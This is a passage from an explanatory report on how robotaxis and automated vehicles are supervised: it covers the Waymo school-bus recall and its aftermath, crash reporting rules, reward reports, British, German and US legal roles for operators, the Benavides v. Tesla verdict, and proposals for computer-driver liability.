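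*Cryptographic Verification Method for an Emergency Vehicle to Non-Emergency Vehicle Communication* (2022) proposes a similar check, in which other vehicles verify an emergency vehicle's identity by radio before they make way for its siren. The check is meant to guard against criminals who fit a vehicle with the lights and markings of an ambulance or police car.

A robotaxi should make way for a siren without waiting for a radio signal to confirm it. A false siren usually delays the robotaxi by a few seconds, whereas a real ambulance with a faulty radio could lose time that its patient needs. Checking identity matters much more when someone wants to get into the car. The consultancy Guidehouse Insights recommends secure authentication for this, so that impostors can't pose as emergency workers, and a uniform approach so that crews don't have to learn a different method for each company.

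Companies could match the strength of the check to the harm that a false order would do:

| Order | Harm if it is false | Check beforehand | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make way for a siren | A few seconds' delay | None | Sensor data, for a short time |
| Leave or avoid an area | Stranded passengers and lost service | Digital key, or a call back to the dispatch centre | Sender, area, times and reason |
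| Move or unlock an occupied car | An attacker reaches the passenger | Dispatch centre confirms the officer is there | Names, voice call and video |
| Reveal a passenger's location or hand over video | Stalking or unlawful surveillance | Legal authority, or a confirmed emergency | Who asked, why, and what the company disclosed |

The checks in the middle rows take time, so a crew facing a fire may need the car moved before anyone has confirmed who they are. A worker who can see firefighters and a fire engine through the car's cameras has enough evidence to move an empty car. If a passenger is inside, the worker should also tell the passenger what is happening and stay on the line.

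A digital key identifies the account that sent an order but doesn't prove that the emergency is real. Officers with genuine access can misuse it, for instance to find a former partner. Records help with this only if someone outside the police unit and the company reviews them, and if passengers can find out afterwards that someone asked for their data.

California's privacy rule is weaker than that. A company must either tell passengers what personal information its driving system collects beyond what it needs to operate safely, or make that information anonymous. The rule doesn't limit what police may request, and it doesn't require companies to record those requests. It also doesn't cover video that a car needs for driving, even though that video may show who was standing on a pavement.

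Passengers may also need protection from people they know. If the person who booked a ride can change its destination from a phone, an abusive partner could redirect someone who is trying to leave. The car should announce any such change in the cabin and let the passenger refuse it or get out.

Identity checks can't prevent the simplest forms of tampering. In 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, and anyone can trap a passenger by standing in front of a car that is designed not to hit people. Manufacturers shouldn't respond by making the car more likely to push past people. The car can keep its doors locked to people outside, record what happens and connect the passenger to a worker who can call the police.

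## Approval, records and investigation over months and years

An officer's gesture or a remote worker's answer affects one car, and an order closing an area to a fleet lasts only as long as the emergency. Regulators, investigators and a company's own engineers work more slowly, but they can change how every car in the fleet drives on every later trip.

Ideally, approval, records and investigation form a cycle. Before the vehicles go into service, the company presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The vehicles then record how they drive, the company reports serious incidents, investigators look for the cause, engineers correct it, and someone checks that the correction worked. This last step is easy to skip, because an engineer who has removed a plausible cause has good reason to think the problem is fixed.

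Each step depends on data that somebody decided to store beforehand. For a car that must stop for school buses, the list looks roughly like this:

| Step | What people need to find out | What the vehicle or company must store |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Whether the car stays put while a stop arm is out | Test results for each software version, and the failure rate the company expects |
| Recording in use | How often the situation comes up | Every encounter with a stopped bus, with place, time and software version |
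| Incident reporting | What happened | Speed, location, the bus's signals, who or what was driving |
| Investigation | Why it happened | Video, what the software detected, the paths it planned, and any remote question and answer with their times |
| Correction | Which cars have the fault | The software on each car and the date it changed |
| Checking | Whether the failure rate fell | The same counts as before, by the same definitions |

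Federal investigators asked Waymo for most of this in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December. They wanted video from at least 30 seconds before each violation to 30 seconds after it, along with the car's planned paths and its predictions of what others would do. They also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. The other records are hard to judge without that number, because 20 illegal passes would be alarming in 1,000 encounters but hard to improve on in a million.

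The recorders that vehicle law requires store much less. Under UN Regulation 157, a car with automated lane keeping must log when the system switches on or off, issues a takeover request or begins an emergency manoeuvre. These entries show whether the person or the car was driving when a crash happened. They would record almost nothing about a car that drove past a school bus, because the system would have stayed on and detected no emergency.

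### A fault that arrived with an update

Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Most of the fleet had the release by mid-September. The software could then treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and would drive the car past the stop arm to clear the road.

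Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then carried on. The same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front and down its left side, close to children getting off. A news report prompted NHTSA to open an inquiry on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the investigators thought similar earlier incidents were likely.

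They were right, and some of the evidence was already on video. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arm. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district searched its footage for Waymo cars only after the Atlanta case, and that its bus drivers had reported nothing. By 20 November the district had found 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

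| Date | Event | Days since first known case |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Waymo's first known case, and the Atlanta incident | 0 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its first inquiry | 25 |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out an urgent software update | 38 |
| 5–17 November | The update reaches all affected cars | 44–56 |
| 20 November | Austin reports 19 violations and demands that Waymo stop at school hours | 59 |
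| 1 December | Cameras film another violation in Austin | 70 |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall | 79 |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus after a remote worker's wrong answer | 112 |
| 3 March | The NTSB publishes its preliminary report | 162 |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix worked | 410 |

The repair was quick by car industry standards. Waymo owns its cars, so it could update all of them in 12 days without asking anyone to visit a garage. It had already finished the work when it filed the recall.

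### Why the recall did not end the violations

Austin ISD's lawyers doubted the update almost immediately. Their *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) points out that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those cars may still have had the old software, since the rollout only began that day, but that can't explain the violation of 1 December. Austin's school police told reporters that this violation showed the November changes had not solved the problem, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. Waymo filed its recall nine days after a camera had recorded the remedy failing, or at least not covering every case.

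The recall report may help explain why. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, although Austin alone had counted 19 violations by then. Some violations may never have led to a citation, but others may have had a different cause that the update did not address. The incident of 12 January certainly had a different cause, since no change to the rule about blocking priority vehicles could have prevented the remote worker's mistake.

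In early December, after every Waymo car had received the update, Austin's school district lent the company seven buses of different makes and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," a district official said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Cameras filmed Waymo cars passing buses on 11, 12 and 19 December, and the district had issued 24 citations by mid-January, according to Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall*. The NTSB reported that another Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route two days after the remote worker's mistake.

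On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a recall fixed the defect, covering 2,895 cars. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A recall query can lead to a demand for a new recall, but opening one does not mean the agency has found that the remedy failed.

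Outsiders cannot check the agency's count. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the filing marks both Waymo's figure and the total as confidential, and lists eight citations from Austin. At least 14 of Austin's violations happened before the update began, so if most incidents came after it, either many later ones have not been made public or NHTSA is counting a different set.

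Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. If that is right, it is good evidence that the improvements worked, because at the old rate Austin alone would have recorded about 30 violations in the 20 or so school weeks between April and early November. But a violation can lead to a citation only if it is detected. Austin has cameras on its buses, whereas the reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to be watching, as Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. The company's claim and the agency's could also both be true, since the violations could have continued through the winter and then stopped. In that case, the fix took about four months longer than Waymo said.

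### What would have shortened the loop

A fleet-wide update came 56 days after the first known case. Another 354 days passed before the federal regulator formally asked whether the update had worked. At the end of 2026, neither that query nor the NTSB's investigation has finished.

The easiest way to save time would have been to catch the fault before the release. It came in with an update to a system that had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, but those miles were driven on earlier software and were no evidence that the update was safe. Koopman argues that if the cars had always passed stopped school buses, Waymo should have known, and if the behaviour was new, the company's testing had missed it. Waymo's account mostly fits the second possibility. An obvious safeguard would be to require every release to pass a set of simulated and staged school-bus stops, and a company could commit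 to this in its safety case.

Checking the fix should also have been fast. If violations occur independently at an average of 1.5 a week, the chance of seeing none in *w* weeks is

P = e^(−1.5w)

which is 5 percent for two weeks and about 1 percent for three. Three clean school weeks of Austin's footage would therefore have been fairly strong evidence that the update had made a difference, provided that the number of cars and buses stayed about the same. It would not have shown that the problem was gone, since a rate of one violation every two months could easily produce three clean weeks. In practice the footage gave a clear answer in the other direction within a fortnight. A rule that the company must report its counts 30 and 90 days after a software recall would have put the December violations in front of federal officials by mid-February.

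While engineers look for the cause of a fault, a company can keep its cars out of the situations where it occurs. Austin asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Four days later, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had done so. Waymo declined to suspend service and said its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

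Waymo has been more cautious with other faults, perhaps because it knew it had no fix for them. According to NHTSA recall notices, it tightened its weather limits while it worked on a remedy after its cars drove into standing water in 2026, and it restricted freeway driving after they entered closed construction zones.

Waymo has a real argument for keeping its cars on the road at school hours. The company told The Independent that they have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, so withdrawing them could put passengers into more dangerous cars. Koopman roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers for illegally passing school buses. Both figures could be true, because one measures injuries and the other violations, and nobody was hurt in the school-bus cases. As alternatives to withdrawing the cars, Koopman suggests putting safety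 drivers in them for a while, or routing them around school buses using the online tools that track the buses.

The penalties gave Waymo little reason to hurry, since twenty-four tickets at $300 each come to $7,200. Failing to answer NHTSA's letter, by contrast, could have cost up to $139 million. Koopman proposes something like the points on a human driver's licence, so that repeated dangerous violations would automatically force a company to stop operating in the conditions where they occur. The scale would need to account for fleet size, because a fleet of 3,000 cars will collect more points than any one driver. But fixing the trigger in advance is sound, because it takes the decision away from a company that has just said the problem is solved.

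NHTSA had asked Waymo about its remote workers before the one in Michigan gave the wrong answer on 12 January 2026. In a December letter, it asked when a remote worker may tell a car to proceed past a stopped bus, and how the company changes the screen those workers use. Waymo's reply was not due until 20 January, as Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reported.

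The NTSB can publish the causes it finds, so that other companies learn from a mistake that Waymo might otherwise have kept to itself. Koopman expects the final report of its investigation to take 12 to 24 months. The board can't order a recall, and its recommendations aren't binding. Koopman lists six recommendations made to federal transport officials since 2015 that drew responses the board rated unacceptable.

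### Crash reports and what they leave out

Since 2021 the federal Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving driver assistance or an ADS. NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025, and companies now have five days instead of one to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. They list less serious ADS crashes in a monthly report.

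The order works reasonably well for what it covers. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January. The agency opened an investigation that day, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). After the Atlanta incident, by contrast, it took 25 days and a news report for the agency to open an investigation.

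A company doesn't have to report that its car passed a school bus if the car didn't hit anyone. The order's main weakness as a form of supervision is that it requires reports only after the harm that the school-bus law exists to prevent. Requiring companies to also report a short list of serious violations, such as passing a stop arm, running a red light or entering a closed railway crossing, would fix much of this weakness. Companies would have to find the violations themselves, but Waymo had already found one in September through its own monitoring.

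### In-service monitoring in the UN draft and in Britain

A draft United Nations global regulation on automated driving systems would impose broader duties. The UN's working party on automated vehicles approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it for a vote in June. It would require a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and physical tests. The manufacturer would then have to monitor its vehicles in use, notify the authorities promptly of serious occurrences and report others at regular intervals. Reportable occurrences include some that don't end in a crash, and an authority could reasonably count illegal passes of school buses among them.

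UN vehicle regulations take effect about six months after adoption at the earliest, so a June vote could not have brought this one into force by the end of 2026. It has two versions, one for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale and one for countries, like the United States, where manufacturers certify their own. A country that votes for the second version must begin considering a national rule, which may take years.

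Britain has passed a law that goes further. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to monitor how well self-driving vehicles perform and to publish their conclusions every year. Officials will be able to demand information from companies, order them to correct a problem, fine them, and suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does. Under such a scheme, an official could have ordered the school-hours pause that Austin could only request. At the end of 2026, the powers over vehicles in use are not yet in force, and the government aims to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

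### Who decides what the cars optimise

In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) examine who decided what a car was supposed to do, whereas investigators usually ask whether the car did it. They write about reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score called a reward. In their view, choosing the score is a matter of public policy as well as engineering, because it settles whose interests count and by how much.

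Suppose a robotaxi fleet makes 600 trips a day between a station and a business district. The main road takes 12 minutes, and a shortcut through a residential neighbourhood takes ten. If the fleet's software minimises travel time, every trip uses the shortcut. Passengers save a total of 20 hours a day, and residents have 600 more cars a day passing their houses. Engineers can add a penalty for using residential streets, but it changes nothing if it is worth less than two minutes and sends every car back to the main road if it is worth more. No safety test can determine how large the penalty should be, and at present an engineer can choose the number without anyone in the neighbourhood knowing it exists.

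Gilbert and colleagues identify several design choices that carry this kind of risk, and most of them turn up in the example:

- The horizon is how far ahead the software counts consequences. A score that ends with the trip leaves out parents who, after a few months of extra traffic, stop letting their children walk to school.
- Designers also decide which information to leave out, such as where the schools and playgrounds are.
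- When many vehicles learn or plan at once, they can change the conditions they were designed for. Six hundred cars may make the shortcut slow, and push other drivers onto the next street.

The effects can also feed back into the score. If the company raised the penalty wherever residents complained, its cars would gradually move to neighbourhoods where people had less time to complain.

Their remedy is a document called a reward report. In it, designers record what the system optimises, why they chose that, whom they consulted, what they expect to happen and when they will review the choice. They also log any changes. A follow-up paper, *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, includes a sample report for a simulated traffic-control system. For the shortcut, a city and a company might agree to a review if more than 200 robotaxis a day used any residential street.

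The school-bus recall shows that such choices matter even without a neighbourhood dispute. Waymo had programmed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, and the remedy stopped this aim from outweighing the duty to stay still for a school bus. A published list of priorities might have led somebody to ask which took precedence. The list alone would probably not have revealed the fault, because the priority was old and only the predictions had changed. The report would also have needed to state the underlying assumption that a car would rarely mistake a loading bus for one it was holding up, and someone would have had to retest that assumption with each release.

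### Cost, trade secrets and slow change

Logging every adjustment would be a heavy burden for companies whose software changes every few weeks. The burden is much lighter if the log covers only changes to what the system optimises or to the assumptions behind it. A company should already be able to produce that list for its own engineers.

Trade secrecy is harder to answer. The exact weights in a planning system may be very valuable to a competitor and could help someone manipulate the cars. A company could give regulators the full record and publish only the objectives and their measurable effects, such as the number of cars on each street. But the November query shows how this arrangement can go wrong. NHTSA has the numbers but the public doesn't, so parents in Austin can't tell whether Waymo's improvement is real. Counts of illegal passes reveal very little about how the software works,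 so the case for keeping them confidential is weak.

The remaining worry is that public review would delay safety fixes. If Waymo had needed a public hearing before it could change how its cars treat priority vehicles, the November update would have arrived later and more cars would have passed school buses. A sensible rule would let companies make urgent safety corrections immediately and explain them afterwards. It would require public review beforehand for decisions that move a burden from one group to another, as the shortcut does. Because companies would have an incentive to call every change urgent, the explanation should have a deadline and include the same before-and-after counts that a recall needs.

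## Which supervisory roles the law recognises

The law lets a police officer order a robotaxi out of a street and lets an official suspend its permit. A remote worker who responds to a car's automated request for help usually has no such legal power. The worker's power comes from the company's software, and most laws deal only with the company.

Legal recognition can grant a power, such as closing an area to a fleet, or impose a duty, such as watching the road. It can also assign liability, which determines who pays or faces punishment when something goes wrong, or grant immunity from liability that would otherwise apply.

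A role can have a power, a duty or liability without the others. An insurer is liable for crashes but has no power over the car, which is harmless because its job is to pay claims. A passenger with a stop button has a power but no duty to use it. Transport for London has a power it can use only once per permit, because the government needs its consent to permit a driverless taxi service in London. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) notes that Transport for London has no other say, and argues that it should take over the licensing.

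It is dangerous to give a supervisor duties and liability without effective power. A driver using driver assistance must catch the car's mistakes and is liable for missing them, even when a mistake leaves too little time to react. This is how operators absorb blame in the way Elish described. Legislators can create the same problem by accident if they give a driver's duties to someone who no longer drives.

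### The driver that the treaties require

The Geneva Convention of 1949 and the Vienna Convention of 1968, the two main treaties on road traffic, require every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it. They place similar requirements on people guiding animals.

The Vienna Convention's members have relaxed its rules on drivers in two steps. Since March 2016, an automated system has satisfied the duty of control if it meets UN vehicle regulations or if the driver can override it or switch it off, but the vehicle still needed a driver. Under Article 34 bis, in force since July 2022, the requirement for a driver is met while the vehicle uses an automated driving system (ADS) that complies with the country's technical rules and its laws on operating such vehicles.

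The exception applies only within the country whose rules the vehicle meets, so German approval doesn't cover a driverless lorry once it crosses into France. Each country must also decide for itself who takes over the driver's duties, which is one reason national models differ so much.

The United States belongs only to the Geneva Convention, which has no such exception and defines a driver as a "person". American states have mostly dealt with this by naming a company, or the system itself, as the vehicle's operator. No international court has ruled on whether that satisfies the treaty.

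### Britain's user-in-charge and licensed operator

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally while nobody controls it or monitors it "with a view to immediate intervention". A car that needs a person to watch it in this way does not qualify, whether that person sits behind the wheel or at a screen. Someone using driver assistance remains an ordinary driver.

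If a self-driving feature needs a person in the driving seat, that person becomes the user-in-charge when the feature is on. The user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives, even if it speeds or runs a red light while they are reading.

The immunity also covers some of what happens just after a handover. If the car pulls out in front of a lorry and the user grabs the wheel a second before the crash, the user is still immune unless they then drove worse than a careful and competent driver would have in that position. This deals with one of the worst features of driver assistance, which is that a person can be blamed for an emergency that began before they took over.

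The immunity has limits:

- It ends when the time allowed by a takeover request runs out, unless the car then fails to deal safely with a user who hasn't responded.
- It doesn't cover a user who walks away from a car that has parked illegally.
- Unpaid tolls remain the user's problem.
- A user who tampers with the car so that it drives itself outside its authorised conditions loses the protection.

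The user-in-charge counts as the driver for everything else. The UK Department for Transport's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, states that they must hold a licence, stay awake and sober, and remain in the driving seat. They may not use a handheld phone, but they may use the car's built-in screen, which switches off when the car issues a takeover request. A user-in-charge who climbs into the back keeps the role until someone else takes over or the feature is off.

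Duty and power match fairly well here, since the person must be ready to respond to a request but needn't notice anything else. The weakness is that a user who claims immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that the takeover period hadn't ended. The evidence will mostly be in the car's data. The Act allows ministers to make companies share data with public authorities and insurers, but a driver facing prosecution will need it just as much.

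Journeys without a user-in-charge need a licensed operator, a company with "general responsibility for the detection of, and response to, problems" during the journey. A second body, the authorised self-driving entity, must ensure that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. If the vehicle does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, ministers can suspend or withdraw its authorisation without having to establish a hypothetical driver's state of mind. Using a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight becomes a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years, or life if the vehicle kills someone.

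The Act creates no separate role for the individual remote worker. The Department for Transport thinks remote assistance "should not be safety critical" and that the ADS should keep final responsibility for the driving. An operator that contracts the work out will stay responsible for it. This puts the duty on whoever designs the questions, sets the shifts and decides how many people to hire. In its call for evidence, the department was still asking what training these workers need and how many vehicles each should support.

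Hardly any of this applies yet. The sections on authorisation, users-in-charge and operators were not in force in June 2026, and full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government brought the part on passenger permits forward to 15 May 2026 to support early pilots, according to Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026). But the government left out the section on civil sanctions for breaking the permit rules, according to Digital Policy Alert, so permit holders have duties before the full set of penalties is in force. No company had launched a fully driverless passenger service in Europe by October.

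### Germany's technical supervisor

German law recognises an individual as supervisor, whereas British law recognises a company. Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving took effect on 28 July 2021 and its detailed operating rules on 1 July 2022, according to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's draft *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (2024). Each driverless vehicle must have a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely switch off its driving system and approve manoeuvres.

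The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. If the vehicle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, it makes a safe stop, proposes a manoeuvre and sends the data needed to judge it. The supervisor assesses the situation and may approve the manoeuvre. The vehicle must then check the manoeuvre and refuse to carry it out if anyone would be endangered. The supervisor must also switch the system off when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, and contact any passengers after a safe stop.

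The supervisor's duty to decide therefore begins only once the vehicle has sent a request and supplied information, which is close to what Sterz and colleagues mean by epistemic access. This arrangement is sensible when the vehicle detects that it has a problem, but nobody has a duty to notice a problem that the vehicle fails to detect.

Germany has had a separate regulation for remote driving since 1 December 2025. It grants exceptions from ordinary traffic rules for remotely steered vehicles, as its official title indicates (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025). Bird & Bird's *Germany* describes the person in the control centre as a human driver, who follows the traffic live through cameras and sensors. The regulation permits trials for five years, according to CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*.

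One worker could be both technical supervisor and remote driver. heise online's *Federal government creates legal basis for the use of remote-controlled cars* describes remote driving as a job for technical supervisors. Such a worker would have a supervisor's duties while approving a manoeuvre, then a driver's duties if they began driving the vehicle remotely a minute later. Control centres will need to record exactly when each role began.

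### American states that name a company or a computer

US states write their own traffic laws, and they differ on who counts as the operator of an automated vehicle. A 2017 Texas law names the owner of the automated driving system (ADS), but only for judging compliance with traffic and vehicle laws. Florida names the ADS itself. In Georgia the operator is the person who causes the vehicle to move with the ADS engaged. California names the person in the driving seat or, if nobody is there, uses a definition similar to Georgia's.

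Florida law defines the software as the operator, which helps police establish that the passenger isn't driving, but software can't pay a fine or appear in court. Texas's definition instead names someone who can pay. California's definition left police with nobody to ticket when a car was empty, so the state now lets them send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer.

None of these four definitions gives the remote worker a role comparable to that of Germany's technical supervisor. A worker in Michigan can decide whether a car in Texas moves, but under Texas traffic law the car's operator is still the company that owns the automated driving system.

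| Role | Who holds it | Main duty | Who answers for the driving | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-in-charge (Britain) | Person in the driving seat | Stay fit to drive and respond to a takeover request | Self-driving entity to the regulator; insurer to the victim | Not in force; expected in late 2027 |
| Licensed operator (Britain) | Company | Detect and respond to problems during the journey | Self-driving entity and operator to the regulator; insurer to the victim | Not in force; expected in late 2027 |
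| Technical supervisor (Germany) | Individual | Assess proposed manoeuvres and switch the system off when necessary | Vehicle's keeper to the victim; supervisor for their own negligence | In force since 2021 |
| Remote driver (Germany) | Individual | Drive | Remote driver and keeper | Five-year trial since December 2025 |
| Operator (Texas) | Owner of the ADS | Comply with traffic law | Owner, for traffic violations only | Law passed in 2017 |
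| Operator (Florida) | The ADS | Comply with traffic law | Unclear, since software can't pay | Law passed in 2019 |
| Operator (Georgia and California) | Whoever sets the system going, if nobody is in the driving seat | Comply with traffic law | That person or company; in California, police notify the manufacturer | In force |

### Benavides v. Tesla

None of the roles in the table covers a driver who is supposed to be watching while the car steers. When such a driver's car crashes, courts have to divide responsibility under ordinary liability law. The most important American example so far is *Benavides v. Tesla*.

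On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides and badly hurt Angulo.

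The victims' side settled with McGee and also sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot was defective because it worked on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to keep drivers paying attention. Tesla replied that McGee alone was at fault. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed.

In August 2025 a federal jury put 33 percent of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. CBT News reports $19.5 million in compensation for Benavides' estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in all. The compensation is Tesla's third of a total of roughly $129 million. Under Florida law a defendant generally pays only its own share, so the victims had to seek the other two-thirds, about $86 million, from McGee, and few drivers could pay that much.

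Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court covering Florida, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. In July the Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that a company can't deserve a $200 million punishment for a crash that the jury blamed mainly on someone else.

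That argument is about punishment, so it could succeed without changing the finding of shared fault. Tesla would then owe about $43 million. The finding matters more for supervision, because the jury accepted that a driver can be mostly to blame for failing to watch and the company partly to blame for how it relied on him. But a single verdict under Florida law doesn't bind other courts, and another jury could divide the fault differently.

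Juries may also be biased against the human driver. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* reports that almost 5,000 people were given cases of shared driving, and that they blamed the human more than the car when both had made mistakes. McGee's behaviour was bad enough to explain his larger share of the blame without such a bias. The bias would matter more in a case where the driver had been watching but reacted late.

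### When a foreseeable lapse is a design fault

The case against Tesla relies on an argument that Canellas and Haga also make about driver assistance in general. The manufacturer knows that many drivers will stop watching. If it could have reduced the resulting danger at a reasonable cost and did not, the design is at fault, even though the driver was also careless.

American courts have accepted similar reasoning since the 1960s, when they began to require that cars protect people reasonably well in a crash. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that manufacturers must take reasonable steps to reduce crash injuries because crashes are foreseeable, rejecting the manufacturers' objection that cars aren't meant to crash. It is at least as foreseeable that a driver will look away from the road when the car steers itself.

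Foreseeability alone isn't enough to show that a car is defective, though. Carmakers can foresee drunk driving, but courts don't treat every car without a breath tester as defective. The injured person must also identify a safeguard that was practical when the company sold the car and would probably have helped. In McGee's case, the possible safeguards were software that kept Autopilot off unsuitable roads and better driver monitoring. Both are plausible, but a camera that waited several seconds before warning him might have warned him too late.

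The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, filed a brief in the Eleventh Circuit supporting Tesla's appeal and objecting to a duty to fit features that aren't standard in the industry. Its worry is fair, because a jury in 2025 was judging a 2019 car, and it's easy to call a safeguard obvious once other companies have adopted it.

But courts have long refused to let an industry set its own standard of care. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although few tug companies supplied them. If common practice were a complete defence, carmakers could avoid liability for poor driver monitoring if poor monitoring was the norm. This seems a real possibility, since the insurance institute rated 11 of 14 systems poor.

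### Widen and Koopman's computer driver

Law professor William Widen and safety researcher Philip Koopman want legislatures to settle these questions in advance. Their central proposal, in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, is a legal fiction called the computer driver. A jury would ask whether an attentive, unimpaired human driver would have taken more care in the same situation. If so, the computer driver would count as negligent and the manufacturer would pay.

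The proposal is attractive because nobody would have to find the fault in the software. It would be enough to show that the car ran a red light and hit someone. In an ordinary product liability case, the injured person has to prove that the design was defective, which usually involves expensive experts and a fight over the company's data. Koopman warns on his blog, Safe Autonomy (2023), that handling such crashes through product liability is "likely to break the court system". *Benavides* gives him some support, since the appeal over a 2019 crash was still going in 2026, though ordinary negligence cases can take a long time too.

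A second reason is constitutional, because in the United States the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers. Software that drives could count as equipment or as a driver. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, argue that calling it a driver leaves the states in charge of liability, as they have always been.

The harder part of the scheme covers shared control. Widen and Koopman's *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023) proposes rules for when responsibility passes between computer and human. While a person supervises, both can be liable, but two conditions protect the person. The car must have effective driver monitoring, and the person is required to intervene only when they could reasonably be expected to know that they should.

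Suppose a car approaches a clearly visible red light for five seconds without slowing. An attentive driver should brake, and one who doesn't shares the fault. If the car instead swerves suddenly at a cyclist, the driver has no reasonable chance to intervene, and the computer driver is solely to blame. This closely follows Koopman's distinction between limitations that drivers can plan for and misbehaviour that they can't.

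The rules also protect injured drivers from losing their own claims. In a few states, such as Alabama and Virginia, people who are even slightly at fault for their own injuries usually recover nothing. A manufacturer there could escape liability by showing that the driver was one second slow to correct the car. Widen and Koopman want clear limits on finding drivers at fault, so that complicated handovers don't become an "overbroad liability shield".

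Criminal law has a similar gap. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, imagine a Level 3 car that speeds badly enough for it to be a felony, or runs a red light and kills someone, without issuing a takeover request. In a state whose law still treats the person in the seat as the driver, a prosecutor might charge that person even if they were reading, as the manufacturer had encouraged them to do. Britain's immunity for users-in-charge is designed to prevent such charges.

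The industry usually replies that existing law is sufficient, and *Benavides* shows that this law can at least produce a large judgment against a carmaker. A stronger objection is that a human standard fits computers badly. The standard may be too low, because a car with sensors facing in every direction should avoid some crashes that no human could. It may also be too high, because a system that halves the number of deaths will still make a few mistakes that no sober person would make, and its manufacturer would pay for all of them.

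The second half of that objection isn't very persuasive. Drivers with excellent records also pay for the crashes they cause, and a manufacturer whose cars crash half as often should have fewer claims to pay. The first half is better, but it only shows that negligence should be a minimum and that product liability should still be available when a car fails to use abilities it has.

The two conditions for supervising drivers are vaguer than they look. Regulators acknowledge that cameras can't tell whether a driver is thinking about the road, so lawyers will argue over what counts as "effective" monitoring. They will also argue over when a driver should have known to intervene, which is already much of what they argue about. But Widen and Koopman (2024) wrote their proposal as statutory definitions, so a legislature could adjust the wording instead of drafting its own.

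### Who answers for a remote worker's mistake

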